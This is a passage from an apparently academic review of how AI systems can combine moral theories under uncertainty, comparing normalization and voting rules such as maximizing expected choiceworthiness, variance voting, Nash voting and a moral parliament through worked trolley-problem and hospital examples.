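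No rule that looks only at these two options and ignores the arbitrary unit of their scores can tell a strong preference from a weak one. On an interval scale, the strength of a preference shows only in the ratio of one gap between scores to another, and two options have only one gap. Changing the unit and the zero point can turn any two unequal scores into 1 and 0, whether they were originally 10,000 and 0 or 0.2 and 0.

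Many practical decisions have only two options, such as whether to comply with a request or refuse it. If a developer wants the size of each model's score difference to count in these decisions, she needs a fixed reference set of options, a justified common unit, or at least a third option.

### An early test with three small models

In 2023, Takeshita and colleagues tested MEC on their three models, fine-tuned from DeBERTa-v3-large, a very small text model by current standards. They gave the theories equal credence and followed Bogosian's procedure, except that they computed each standard deviation over the options at hand rather than over his general set, because representative actions are hard to select.

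The main test used short descriptions of everyday acts from the commonsense part of ETHICS. None of these descriptions were in the three models' fine-tuning data. Workers had labelled each act as wrong or not wrong, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Agreement with commonsense labels |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 76.5% |
| Deontological | 71.5% |
| Virtue ethics | 77.1% |
| All three combined | 82.3% |

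The combination beat the best single model by about five percentage points. Takeshita and colleagues expected an improvement because combining classifiers usually cancels some of their errors. A simple calculation suggests that this effect is enough to explain the gain. If the three models made their mistakes independently, a plain majority vote would be right 84.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the combined system was.

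Takeshita and colleagues do not specify which set of scores they normalized over in this test. Each item is a single sentence, and a single score has no spread to divide by, so they must have used a larger batch. They also used 1,000 labelled commonsense examples to help choose the utilitarian model's cut-off between wrong and not wrong, so this model's result depends partly on the labels it was tested against.

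In a smaller test, three doctoral students in philosophy judged the verdicts on 20 pairs of acts from the same data. They lacked the context to assess four of the pairs. On the other 16, they agreed with 14 of the combined system's verdicts and with 13 from Delphi, an earlier model trained on a large collection of commonsense judgements.

If Takeshita and colleagues normalized over each pair, as their description of the method implies, the proof above applies. The system would then have been a majority vote, choosing whichever act at least two of the three models preferred, although the paper doesn't say this. A deontological preference of 0.51 to 0.50 would have counted as much as one of 0.99 to 0.01. A possible exception is when the same trait word fitted both acts best, because the virtue model would then be indifferent and the other two would either agree or cancel out.

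All three students said that neither system would help an expert in ethics, and two said that neither would help anyone else, mainly because neither gives reasons for its verdicts. Two of the three preferred Delphi's single answer to a ranking of options.

Takeshita and colleagues did not compare their normalization with any other, so their results cannot show whether dividing by the standard deviation helped. Even with such a comparison, the commonsense labels could not have settled which weighting is right. Testing against them favors the weights that best reproduce ordinary opinion, and Takeshita and colleagues turned to moral theories partly because ordinary opinion may be mistaken. They point out that a Kantian model that always condemns lying ought to disagree with common sense in some cases. Their data also contained few controversial questions and no real dilemmas, the cases where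 the weighting matters most.

### Later systems

Researchers have since built more capable systems that combine moral judgements, but their experiments address other questions. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) prompted a language model to reason in turn as a consequentialist, a deontologist, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and an advocate of social justice. In one task, an agent has to fetch milk quickly in a room full of babies, some of them crying, and can move up, down, left or right. For each framework, the language model divides a total belief of 1 among the available moves. A formula merges the five sets of beliefs, and the result becomes a reward for training the agent.

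Making beliefs sum to 1 is itself a narrow normalization, since an added move can only gain belief that other moves lose. The two-option result doesn't apply to it because its zero isn't arbitrary. If one framework divides its belief 0.9 to 0.1 and another 0.6 to 0.4, the normalization preserves that difference. But the difference reflects the language model's confidence in a move, which may have little to do with how much the framework has at stake. Dubey and colleagues report that their method is more consistent than other ways of merging beliefs. All these methods start from numbers that already share a scale, so the comparison doesn't test how to put theories on a common scale.

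*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to comparing scoring rules. It combines numerical moral ratings from four or five language models and compares a simple mean with a statistical method that estimates a consensus from noisy ratings. However, it combines different models' ratings, not different theories' scores. Treating an outlier as an error makes sense when the models rate an act by the same standard, but if a deontological model is the outlier because the act breaks a promise, the disagreement may be what the developer wanted it to contribute.

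*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks the theories by priority instead of normalizing their scores. In its running example, an agent could steal insulin. The agent steals it if utilitarianism ranks above an absolute ban on stealing, but not if the ban ranks higher. This method needs no reference set, but a lower-ranked theory cannot outweigh a higher-ranked one, however much is at stake.

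None of these experiments compares range, variance and Borda normalization of the same theories' scores, or a narrow reference set with a fixed one. Anyone who already has framework-tuned models could easily make these comparisons by recomputing the verdicts from saved scores. Comparing the narrow rules would require dilemmas with at least three actions, because the rules must all agree on two-action dilemmas like An and Du's. A researcher who tested them only on two-action dilemmas might wrongly conclude that the choice of normalization doesn't matter.

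## Normalization across a sequence of decisions

In the four-option example, the assistant makes one choice, and each reply is a complete option. A robot or software agent takes many small actions in a row, and most of them matter morally only because of what they lead to. Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty mostly discuss complete options, so their rules don't specify what such an agent should normalize. Ecoffet and Lehman studied this question using reinforcement learning and say they produced the first concrete implementation of moral uncertainty. They wrote each theory's scores by hand, so their experiments test ways of combining theories but don't test framework-tuned models.

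### How later choices affect an action's value

The agent moves around a grid one square at a time while a runaway trolley heads for a group of people. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns and hits one bystander instead. Stepping towards the switch harms nobody. The value of that step under each theory depends on whether the agent will stay on the switch. That in turn depends on how the agent combines the theories at the next step.

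Ecoffet and Lehman therefore define Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) as the total choiceworthiness, on theory *i*, of taking action *a* in situation *s* and then following the compromise policy. A policy is a rule that selects an action in every situation, and the compromise policy is the one that results from combining the theories. Suppose the agent takes action *a*, arrives in situation *s*′ and takes action *a*′ there. Training then moves Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) towards

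Wᵢ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γᵢ × Qᵢ(*s*′, *a*′)

Wᵢ is the choiceworthiness of the step just taken, and γᵢ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later steps. Researchers call this update SARSA, after the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action.

A more common method, Q-learning, uses the theory's highest value in *s*′ instead of the value of the action the agent takes there. It therefore assumes, for each theory, that the agent's next action will be the one that theory scores highest, an error known as the illusion of control. Suppose a guard protects a large man whose body would stop the trolley, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push the man. With invented numbers, the utilitarian score is −1 if the man dies and −4 if the trolley hits four people. The deontological score is −0.5 for the lie and −4 for the push. The two theories have equal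 credence, and their scores share a scale.

Once the agent has lied, deontology opposes the push by 4 and utilitarianism favours it by 3, so the agent doesn't push. But Q-learning values the lie as if the push would follow, which gives the lie a utilitarian advantage of 3 and a deontological disadvantage of 0.5. The agent therefore lies, then lets the trolley hit the four people. That is worse than doing nothing on the deontological scores and no better on the utilitarian ones. With SARSA, the lie has no utilitarian advantage because no push will follow, so the agent doesn't lie.

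Ecoffet and Lehman's agents behaved the same way when trained with Q-learning, often lying without pushing. Agents trained with SARSA did so only rarely, which Ecoffet and Lehman attribute to imperfect training.

### The Variance-SARSA rule

The next step is to put the Q-values on a common scale. For *k* available actions, with μᵢ(*s*) as the mean of theory *i*'s values in situation *s*, Ecoffet and Lehman compute

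σᵢ² = average over situations of (1/*k*) × Σₐ (Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − μᵢ(*s*))²

The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − μᵢ(*s*)) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

The constant ε, one millionth, prevents division by zero when a theory is indifferent in every situation. The paper calls the decision rule variance voting and the training algorithm Variance-SARSA. The algorithm computes the variance within each situation, averages these variances, and then takes the square root. A theory's multiplier is therefore the same in every situation, so large gaps between its values stay larger than small ones.

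Ecoffet and Lehman derive the averaging from an imagined vote:

1. Each theory has the same budget of votes for *n* decisions, and a vote costs its own square.
2. A theory's votes must be a rescaling of its values, (Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − β(*s*)) / α, so that they represent its preferences honestly.
3. Adding the same number to every action's vote doesn't affect the choice, so the cheapest β(*s*) is the mean μᵢ(*s*).
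4. A smaller α makes the votes larger. With a budget of *n* × *k*, the smallest affordable α² is the average variance.

The result depends on the square in step 1. If step 1 used the absolute size of a vote instead, the same steps would lead to the mean absolute deviation, the main alternative to the standard deviation in single decisions.

The derivation also assumes a fixed sequence of situations, but an agent's choices affect which situations it meets. Ecoffet and Lehman give an example in which training never settles as a result. Two theories have equal credence. In the first situation, action 0 is worth 100 on Theory 2 and nothing on Theory 1, and action 1 is worth the reverse. Action 0 leads to a second situation in which more is at stake on Theory 2, so while the agent chooses action 0, the average variances are 1,252 for Theory 1 and 1,300 for Theory 2. Theory 1's smaller variance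 gives it slightly larger votes, and the agent changes to action 1. Action 1 leads to a situation with the stakes reversed, so the agent changes back. An agent that chose each action half the time would be stable. The paper outlines an algorithm that might find such policies but doesn't test it.

### Trolley problems on a grid

The experiments use four versions of the trolley problem. For each training episode, Ecoffet and Lehman drew new credences and a new value of X, the number of people in the trolley's path, from between 1 and 10, allowing fractions. Each agent trained for 10 million steps. Ecoffet and Lehman then ran it on 300 credences combined with 300 values of X and plotted its choices, so the boundary between two choices shows the threshold credence for each X.

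They trained each variant only once. When a boundary kept moving during training, they published the plot they judged most representative of the equilibrium. This happened mostly with Nash voting, another rule they tested. The plots are good evidence of large differences between the rules but weak evidence of a boundary's exact position.

In the classic version, the utilitarian score is −1 for each person harmed. The deontological score counts only harm that the agent causes, so it is −1 for turning the trolley and 0 for doing nothing. The thresholds in the table are calculations for a simplified one-step version, not results from the paper. The agent chooses once between turning the trolley and doing nothing, and every value of X from 1 to 10 is equally likely. (On the grid, σ also covers the steps before that choice, so the boundaries can lie elsewhere.)

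| Rule, with the deontological score for turning the trolley | Threshold credence in deontology, X = 2 | X = 5 | X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEC on raw scores, −1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| MEC on raw scores, −10 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Variance voting, −1 or −10 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The agent turns the trolley if its credence in deontology is below the threshold. Scoring the prohibition as −10 instead of −1 expresses the same preferences, but at X = 10 it lowers MEC's threshold from 0.90 to 0.47. Variance voting's threshold stays the same because σ also grows tenfold. In Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agents, the boundary likewise moved under MEC and did not move under variance voting. The test confirms that the trained networks keep a property the formula guarantees. It doesn't show that variance is a better normalization than others, since dividing by an average range would also have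 removed the factor of ten.

Averaging over situations also makes the rule sensitive to stakes. In the one-step version, the utilitarian standard deviation is 2.60 and the deontological one is 0.5. With equal credences, the agent turns the trolley only if (X − 1) / 2.60 is greater than 1 / 0.5, which means X must exceed about 6.2. If the agent instead normalized within each decision, the threshold for credence in utilitarianism would be 0.5 for every X above 1, as it always is with two options.

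The figure of 6.2 depends on the training cases. If X ranged from 1 to 100, the utilitarian standard deviation would be 28.6, and with equal credence in the two theories the agent would turn the trolley only if X exceeded about 58. An agent trained on these larger disasters would let ten people die to spare one, although neither theory had changed.

### The doomsday action

Another version adds an action that harms many people and scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Both theories rank it last, but under variance voting, adding it made Ecoffet and Lehman's agent do nothing, as deontology prefers, in many cases where the agent had previously turned the trolley.

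In the one-step version, the doomsday action multiplies the deontological standard deviation by 9, from 0.5 to 4.5, and the utilitarian one by 54, from 2.6 to 140. Utilitarianism's influence over the ordinary choice, relative to deontology's, therefore falls to a sixth of what it was. At X = 10, the threshold falls from about 0.63 to about 0.22. With equal credences, the agent no longer turns the trolley for any X up to 10, because X would have to exceed 32. By comparison, deleting the pointless lie from the four-option example moved its threshold by only 0.03.

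The direction of the shift depends on two invented numbers. If the deontological score for doomsday were −1,000, which seems reasonable for a theory on which mass killing is abhorrent, the threshold at X = 10 would rise to 0.97.

One remedy is to delete any action that every theory ranks below some alternative before computing the variances. Ecoffet and Lehman reply that a third theory that ranks doomsday highly, even one with a tiny credence, would bring back both the action and the problem. Another remedy is to compute the variances once and keep them. With the figures from the classic version, the threshold would stay at 0.63 after the doomsday action appeared, but the developer would have to justify leaving a real possibility out of the reference set.

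### Voting with a limited budget

The doomsday action had no such effect on Nash voting, the paper's other main rule. Each theory gets the same budget of votes for a whole episode. At every step, each theory's network votes for or against each action. The agent multiplies the votes by the theories' credences, takes the action with the highest total and subtracts the cost of the votes from the budgets. Each network learns to vote in the way that earns its theory the most choiceworthiness. The rule is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing only its own strategy.

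The rule needs no common scale, because multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten doesn't change which votes are best for that theory. But the networks can vote tactically. If an episode contains only one decision, a network gains nothing by saving votes, so it uses its whole budget however little is at stake. Ecoffet and Lehman found that in the classic trolley problem, the theory with more credence won at every value of X. When an episode contained two trolley problems, the networks saved votes if the first had low stakes, and the rule became somewhat sensitive to stakes.

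Nash voting can also miss a compromise. The version that tests this has three outcomes:

| Outcome | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pushes a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| The agent turns the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| The agent does nothing | −X | 0 |

Turning the trolley is nearly the best outcome on both theories when X is large. Variance voting chose it whenever the credences were fairly similar. In a one-step calculation with X = 10, variance voting chooses it for any credence in deontology between 0.20 and 0.86. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting chose only to push or to do nothing.

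Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 0.55, both networks have a budget of 1, and each vote uses up budget equal to its absolute size. If the utilitarian network uses its whole budget to vote for the push, the push leads by 0.55. The deontological network can reduce that lead by at most 0.45, by voting against the push, for another action or both. The majority theory's network can therefore always secure its first choice.

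When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the networks without knowing which theory they would face, Nash voting occasionally chose the compromise. They also worry, but did not test, that a network might steer the agent into situations with high stakes for a rival so that the rival runs out of votes.

Credence multiplies the votes rather than the budget so that dividing a theory into identical variants does not increase its influence. Suppose credence set the budget and casting v votes used v² of it. With credences of 0.4 in deontology and 0.6 in utilitarianism, the votes would be √0.4 = 0.63 and √0.6 = 0.77, so utilitarianism would win. If the designer divided deontology into two variants with credences of 0.2 each and identical verdicts, their combined vote would be 2 × √0.2 = 0.89, and deontology would win.

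### A parliament of moral theories

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) also gives theories votes instead of a common scale, but lets them bargain. Bostrom (2009) published an early sketch of the idea. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence. The delegates can trade votes, propose new options and agree on compromises before they vote. The right choice under moral uncertainty is whatever the parliament would decide.

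The delegates expect a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a small minority can then affect the outcome, so the majority has a reason to offer concessions. To keep an option with hardly any support from winning by luck, Newberry and Ord stipulate that the option with the most votes actually wins, and that the delegates don't know this. A program could easily implement this deception, but the deception makes it harder to present the result as something the theories would agree to.

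Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40 per cent credence in a utilitarianism that counts only humans, 30 per cent in one that also counts other vertebrates, 10 per cent in one that counts all animals, including clams, and 20 per cent in a theory that forbids pork. Her favourite theory, the first, recommends the pork pie. The dish most likely to be permissible is linguine with clams, at 50 per cent. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. They say "probably" because they have no formula for the outcome of the bargaining, and a developer would need one.

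They argue that a parliament can find compromises that MEC can't. Suppose option A scores 10 on one theory and 0 on another, option B scores 0 and 10, and option C scores 4 on both. For any credences and multipliers, A or B has a higher weighted sum than C. If C scores 6 on both, it wins only when the first theory has between 40 and 60 per cent of the total weight. Variance voting has the same limitation because it is also a weighted sum. In the one-step version of the three-outcome trolley problem, it never turns the trolley if X is below about 2.33. Whether this is a fault depends on how much one values compromise for its own sake. An even chance of A or B gives each theory an expected score of 5, which is better than C's 4.

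The parliament can handle sequences of decisions poorly. Suppose three equally credible theories face three proposals. Each proposal gains 1 on two theories and loses 3 on the third, and a different theory loses each time. If the delegates vote on each proposal separately, all three pass by two votes to one, and every theory ends up with −1. Rejecting all three would have left every theory at 0. Normalizing within each two-option decision would have the same result, since it is equivalent to a majority vote here.

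The delegates could avoid this by bargaining over all three proposals together. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that separate votes can produce a sequence of decisions that every theory considers worse than another available sequence, but that a single vote on every decision in a lifetime is too complex to give practical guidance.

### What each rule gives up

Arrow's impossibility theorem explains why none of these voting rules is free of faults. Ecoffet and Lehman restate two of its conditions for an agent's actions. Pareto efficiency means that the agent doesn't choose an action if every theory prefers another available one. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that if the agent chooses A over B, adding a third action doesn't make it choose B. With three or more options, a deterministic voting rule can satisfy both conditions for every possible set of preferences only if it always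 follows one theory. The theorem applies to rules that don't compare the strength of preferences across theories. MEC on raw scores avoids this problem if the theories share a unit, because adding an action doesn't change the other actions' sums. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (2025) makes the general point that, when agents each have their own costs and conditions like Arrow's hold, deciding which costs are comparable essentially determines the formula for combining them.

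Variance voting is Pareto efficient. Every multiplier is positive, so an action that is better than another on some theory and no worse on any has a higher weighted sum. The doomsday test shows that variance voting violates independence. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but do not prove, that Nash voting satisfies independence but is not Pareto efficient, since the doomsday action didn't affect it and Nash equilibria can leave every party worse off than necessary.

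The parliament also violates independence, at least when delegates vote on each choice without bargaining. In a cycle like the one among the three job applicants, the option that wins when all three are available would lose to one of the other two if the remaining option were absent.

An agent could avoid Arrow's theorem by choosing at random. Under the random dictator rule, it draws one theory, with a probability equal to its credence in that theory, and does what the theory recommends. This rule never produces a compromise, and it becomes dangerous when used repeatedly. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent that favours shutting down the whole internet. An agent that drew a new theory for every decision would have a 63 per cent chance of shutting down the internet within 1,000 decisions.

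### Theories that discount the future differently

Variance-SARSA avoids the parliament's problem with sequences if the variances have stopped changing and every theory has the same discount factor. Ecoffet and Lehman note that learning a separate Q-value for each theory is then equivalent to learning one Q-value for a fixed weighted sum of the theories' scores. An agent that maximizes this sum over the whole sequence rejects the three proposals.

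The formula allows each theory its own discount factor, but the experiments set them all to 1. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows what can go wrong when they differ. An agent chooses between work and play every day. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so its value halves with each day of delay. Work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the discounted values of play and work gives 1.00 for playing forever, 3.00 for working forever and 3.20 for playing today and working from tomorrow. The agent therefore plays today, but the totals are the same the next day, so it plays every day and follows the worst of the three plans.

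SARSA would not solve this agent's problem. Whatever the agent will do tomorrow, playing today gains 0.5 and loses 0.3, so at these weights it plays every day. Pitis proves that no rule for combining objectives with arbitrary discount factors can satisfy a short list of conditions, mainly the standard axioms for choice under risk, indifference between options that are equally good on every objective, and consistency between today's plans and tomorrow's choices. He avoids this result by letting rewards depend on what the agent has already done, which requires one extra parameter for each objective. The problem could easily arise with moral theories, since a utilitarian may value future welfare as highly as present welfare while a deontologist cares more about what the agent does now.

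### Scaling or ranking whole policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) combines the preferences of people with different reward functions. It rescales each person's rewards so that the worst possible policy earns a total of 0 and the best earns 1, which is range normalization over complete policies. It also adapts the Borda rule, scoring a policy by the share of all policies that it beats. The paper represents policies as points in a geometric space and measures this share as a volume, because listing the policies would be impractical. Even 20 situations with four actions each allow more than a trillion deterministic policies.

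Normalizing over whole policies preserves information about stakes but doesn't remove the doomsday problem. In the one-step trolley problem, a weighted sum with this range normalization gives a threshold of 0.67 at X = 10. Adding the doomsday action lowers the threshold to 0.23, almost the same drop as under variance voting.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* also applies its priority ranking of theories to complete plans. In its insulin example, a man who has lost his supply has a 40 per cent chance of surviving each hour that he waits. The next delivery is two hours away, so he has only a 16 per cent chance of surviving if he waits for it. An agent that considered one hour at a time would miss this.

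Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, discuss an agent that ranks its rewards in a similar way, so the scales of the rewards don't matter. They object that the order of importance is the same in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in another situation a promise might matter more than someone's welfare.

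## Weights that change with context, agreement or training

Knoks and Slavkovik's objection also applies to fixed credences. If deontology has a credence of 0.4, MEC multiplies its scores by 0.4 whether the system is advising on a dinner invitation or a rescue. Szabo and Modgil therefore let credences vary with the situation and between the options in a single decision. Other methods change a theory's influence automatically, based on how much it agrees with other theories or how widely its scores vary during training.

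### Lowering a theory's credence for one action

Developers usually estimate public support for moral theories from people's answers to simplified dilemmas, in which the facts are certain. Szabo and Modgil argue that a system should adjust these estimates when it meets complications that the dilemmas left out. In their main example, the firefighting robot is in a burning hospital and can again save only one of two rooms. The left room holds insulin, which is scarce because of a military blockade, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. The robot predicts that the blockade will continue, so saving the insulin should save more lives. But it lacks the time or computing power for a fuller analysis, which would have shown that the blockade would probably end soon. Unlike the duty to help a person in immediate danger, the utilitarian case for saving the insulin depends on this forecast.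 Szabo and Modgil conclude that utilitarianism should have less credence in the evaluation of the left room.

A theory that relies on rules should lose credence in an emergency that nobody foresaw. For example, the people who banned vehicles from a park were probably not thinking of ambulances.

To make the adjustment, the developer gives each theory *t* a reliability *g* for each action *x*, above 0 and at most 1. The first of two rules multiplies the reliability by the starting credence:

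c(*x*, *t*) = α × g(*x*, *t*) × c(*t*)

The constant α makes the credences for each action sum to 1. Suppose utilitarianism starts at 0.6 and deontology at 0.4, and every reliability is 1 except utilitarianism's for the left room, which is 0.1. Multiplying each starting credence by its reliability gives 0.06 and 0.4 for the left room, so the adjusted credences are 0.13 and 0.87. For the right room they stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The second rule takes the smaller of the reliability and the starting credence, then rescales, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 for the left room.

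The second rule can change the credences of two theories even when the context counts equally against both, an effect that Szabo and Modgil do not discuss. If theories with credences of 0.99 and 0.01 both have a reliability of 0.1, the rule changes their credences to 0.91 and 0.09. The product rule leaves them at 0.99 and 0.01.

Szabo and Modgil offer the two rules as illustrations, with invented reliabilities, and don't claim that people reason this way or that machines should. They also prove that, with suitable reliabilities, either rule can turn any starting credences into any others. Publishing credences of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore commits a developer to very little unless she also limits the reliabilities. For example, if the product rule used a single reliability of at least 0.5 for each theory and action, the odds between two theories could change by at most a factor of two.

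Szabo and Modgil suggest that a user could supply the reliabilities in conversation. In their example, a travel assistant helps Sally choose between Malaga and Lanzarote. She prefers Malaga for its lower carbon footprint. The assistant reminds her that she has previously insisted on good-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. Sally replies that she will hardly be in the hotel, so sustainability matters more this time. She has given a reason for changing the weights, and she can later withdraw that reason.

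### When every theory prefers the option that loses

The weak Pareto principle requires that if every theory scores one option above another, the combined ranking does too. MEC with fixed credences satisfies this principle, but Szabo and Modgil prove that MEC violates it when either adjustment rule makes credences differ by action.

The proof uses two options, A and B. Every theory scores B above A, but one theory scores A higher than another theory scores B. The context can put almost all the credence for A on the first theory and almost all the credence for B on the second. The weighted sums are then close to those two scores, so A wins.

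Their example returns to the hospital with two forms of utilitarianism. Act utilitarianism calculates the consequences of each act. Two-level utilitarianism follows established rules where it has them and calculates otherwise. The robot's computing power is now so limited that all its calculations have a reliability of 0.1. Two-level utilitarianism has a rule about saving lives that covers the right room, so its evaluation of that room has a reliability of 1. The product rule gives these credences:

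| | Credence, left room | Score, left room | Credence, right room | Score, right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer the left room by one point, but MEC picks the right room. (With the second adjustment rule, the left room would win by 2.5 to 2.4.)

The result comes from the zero points of the two scales. Two-level utilitarianism gives each room three points more than act utilitarianism does, which has no bearing on which room is better. With fixed credences, those three points would add the same amount to both sums. Here the right room gets 87 per cent of them and the left room only 40 per cent. In general, adding a constant *k* to all of a theory's scores changes the gap between the left and right rooms' sums by

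*k* × (credence for the left room − credence for the right room)

This is zero only if the theory has the same credence for both rooms. So if credences differ by action, a developer has to justify each scale's zero point as well as its unit.

The choice of zero can also determine which option scores higher when the theories disagree. In the four-option example, the lie that averts a large loss and the truthful offer have range-normalized utilitarian scores of 1 and 0.1, and the credence in deontology is 0.4. If the consequences of the lie are hard to predict, so that utilitarianism has a reliability of 0.7 for it, the product rule lowers utilitarianism's credence for the lie from 0.6 to 0.51. If the deontological model gives 1 to permitted options and 0 to forbidden ones, the lie scores higher than the truthful offer, 0.51 to 0.46. If it gives 0 to permitted options and −1 to forbidden ones,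 which seems at least as natural for a theory of prohibitions, the truthful offer scores higher, 0.06 to 0.02.

One possible remedy, which Szabo and Modgil do not propose, is to subtract each theory's mean from its scores. In the hospital, the left room then scores 0.5 and the right room −0.5 under both theories, so the left room wins at any credences. With only two options, an option that every theory ranks higher always wins, because its centred scores are all positive and the other option's are all negative.

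With three options, centring doesn't guarantee that the combined scores preserve a preference both theories share. Suppose one theory's centred scores for A, B and C are 5, 4 and −9, and another's are −4, −5 and 9. Both theories prefer A to B. But if the credence in the first theory is 0.1 when scoring A and 0.9 when scoring B, with the rest going to the second theory, the weighted sums are −3.1 for A and 3.1 for B, so B ranks above A.

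Szabo and Modgil interpret the violation as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. They do not think it is necessarily a fault. In their account of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, every department admitted a higher proportion of women than men, but the university as a whole admitted a higher proportion of men, because more women had applied to the departments that rejected most applicants. The theories correspond to departments, the two rooms to women and men, and the credences to the proportions applying to each department.

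The comparison with Berkeley's admissions explains the arithmetic but doesn't show that the verdict is right. A score of 3 may mean different things on two theories, whereas an admission rate of 10 per cent means the same in every department. Also, the way to find out whether Berkeley's departments favoured men is to look at the rates within each department, and the equivalent figures here favour the left room.

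A better argument for the right room is that both theories prefer the left one because of the same hasty forecast, so their agreement is weak evidence. But a developer can include that doubt in the scores by having each theory multiply the lives the insulin would save by the chance that the blockade lasts. If the chance is small enough, both theories will prefer the right room and there is no violation to explain. The robot must be able to estimate how likely its forecast is to be wrong, though, and a small robot in a fire may not manage that.

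### Merging five perspectives by agreement

Dubey and colleagues take the beliefs of each of their five moral perspectives from GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model. They explicitly treat the perspectives as sensors, and merge the beliefs with a procedure that Xiao published in 2019 for combining readings from several sensors. They don't use credences to weight the perspectives.

1. For every pair of perspectives, compute the Belief Jensen–Shannon Divergence. This is the entropy of their averaged beliefs minus the average of their separate entropies, where entropy measures how evenly beliefs are divided. It is 0 if the two perspectives agree exactly.
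2. Average each perspective's divergence from the other four. Its credibility is 1 divided by that average.
3. Multiply the credibility by e^H, where H is the entropy of the perspective's own beliefs.
4. Rescale the results to sum to 1, and use them as weights to average the five sets of beliefs.
5. Combine this average with itself four times using Dempster's rule, from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. The rule multiplies the beliefs in each action and rescales the products, so the overall effect is to raise each average belief to the fifth power and rescale.

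A perspective that diverges from the others therefore loses weight at step 2. If four perspectives agree exactly and the fifth differs, the fifth's average divergence is four times that of each of the others. It gets 1/17 of the credibility, or about 6 per cent, instead of an equal share of 20 per cent. The size of the difference does not affect this figure. If three perspectives agree with each other and the other two also agree with each other, the two together get 31 per cent instead of 40.

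Step 3 further reduces the weight of a perspective whose belief is concentrated on one action. With natural logarithms, a perspective whose belief is divided evenly among four actions has a factor of 4, and one whose belief is all on a single action has a factor of 1. Deontology would often lose weight twice, because a strict prohibition can both conflict with the other perspectives and leave no doubt about what to do.

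An invented example compares the method with the three simpler rules that Dubey and colleagues tested. Four perspectives assign a belief of 0.6 to breaking a promise and 0.4 to keeping it. The fifth assigns all its belief to keeping it.

| Rule | Break the promise | Keep the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 |
| Average belief | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Highest belief from any perspective, rescaled | 0.375 | 0.625 |
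| Divergence, entropy and Dempster's rule | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The average favours keeping the promise, because one strong belief outweighs four mild ones. The fusion method reduces the fifth perspective's weight to about 3 per cent, then turns a modest majority into a large one. With only two perspectives, the divergences would be equal, so step 2 would give both equal credibility and step 3 would favour the less certain one.

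Dubey and colleagues tested the method on two simple tasks. They first trained an agent to reach its practical goal, then trained it further with the merged beliefs as a reward and a penalty for departing too far from what it had learned. In the milk task, the room is a grid of 64 squares with five crying babies and six sleeping ones, and the agent should soothe the crying babies without waking the others. It learned to do this almost perfectly, though a handwritten reward worked even better. Some of the agent's mistakes came from the language model's poor spatial reasoning. The model's answers would identify a sleeping baby to the right and include an objection to waking it, but still recommend moving right.

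In the other task, a car on a five-lane road should avoid collisions, stay in its lane and pick up elderly women stranded in traffic. An agent trained on a handwritten reward rescued the most women but also had many collisions and lane changes. An agent trained on simulated human feedback rescued about ten women and had about four collisions. The agent trained on merged beliefs rescued more than ten, and Dubey and colleagues judged that it had not lost too much of its driving ability. Compared with voting, averaging and taking the highest belief, the fusion method did best on most of the moral goals in the two tasks, but not on staying in lane.

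Dubey and colleagues chose those goals in advance, so a perspective that conflicted with them could only lower the score. Under the consequentialist perspective, for example, the agent tended to stay in the same lane and rescued fewer women than under the others. The results show that merged beliefs can train an agent to soothe babies and rescue pedestrians, but not that each perspective had an appropriate influence. Neither task includes a dilemma in which one theory has good reason to differ from the rest.

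### When disagreement is error and when it is a moral difference

Reducing an outlier's weight is reasonable only if all the sources apply the same standard, which deontology and utilitarianism do not. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, by Chenchen Yuan and colleagues, meets that condition because it merges the scores of several language models within each theory. The models rated the moral acceptability of 42,501 everyday dilemmas from 0 to 1 under five standards: justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common sense. The method assumes that each dilemma is either acceptable or unacceptable under a standard, and that each model's ratings are noisy, with one average for acceptable cases and another for unacceptable ones. It alternates between estimating the consensus from the models' reliability and their reliability from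 the consensus. Models have more influence if their ratings clearly and consistently separate acceptable cases from unacceptable ones.

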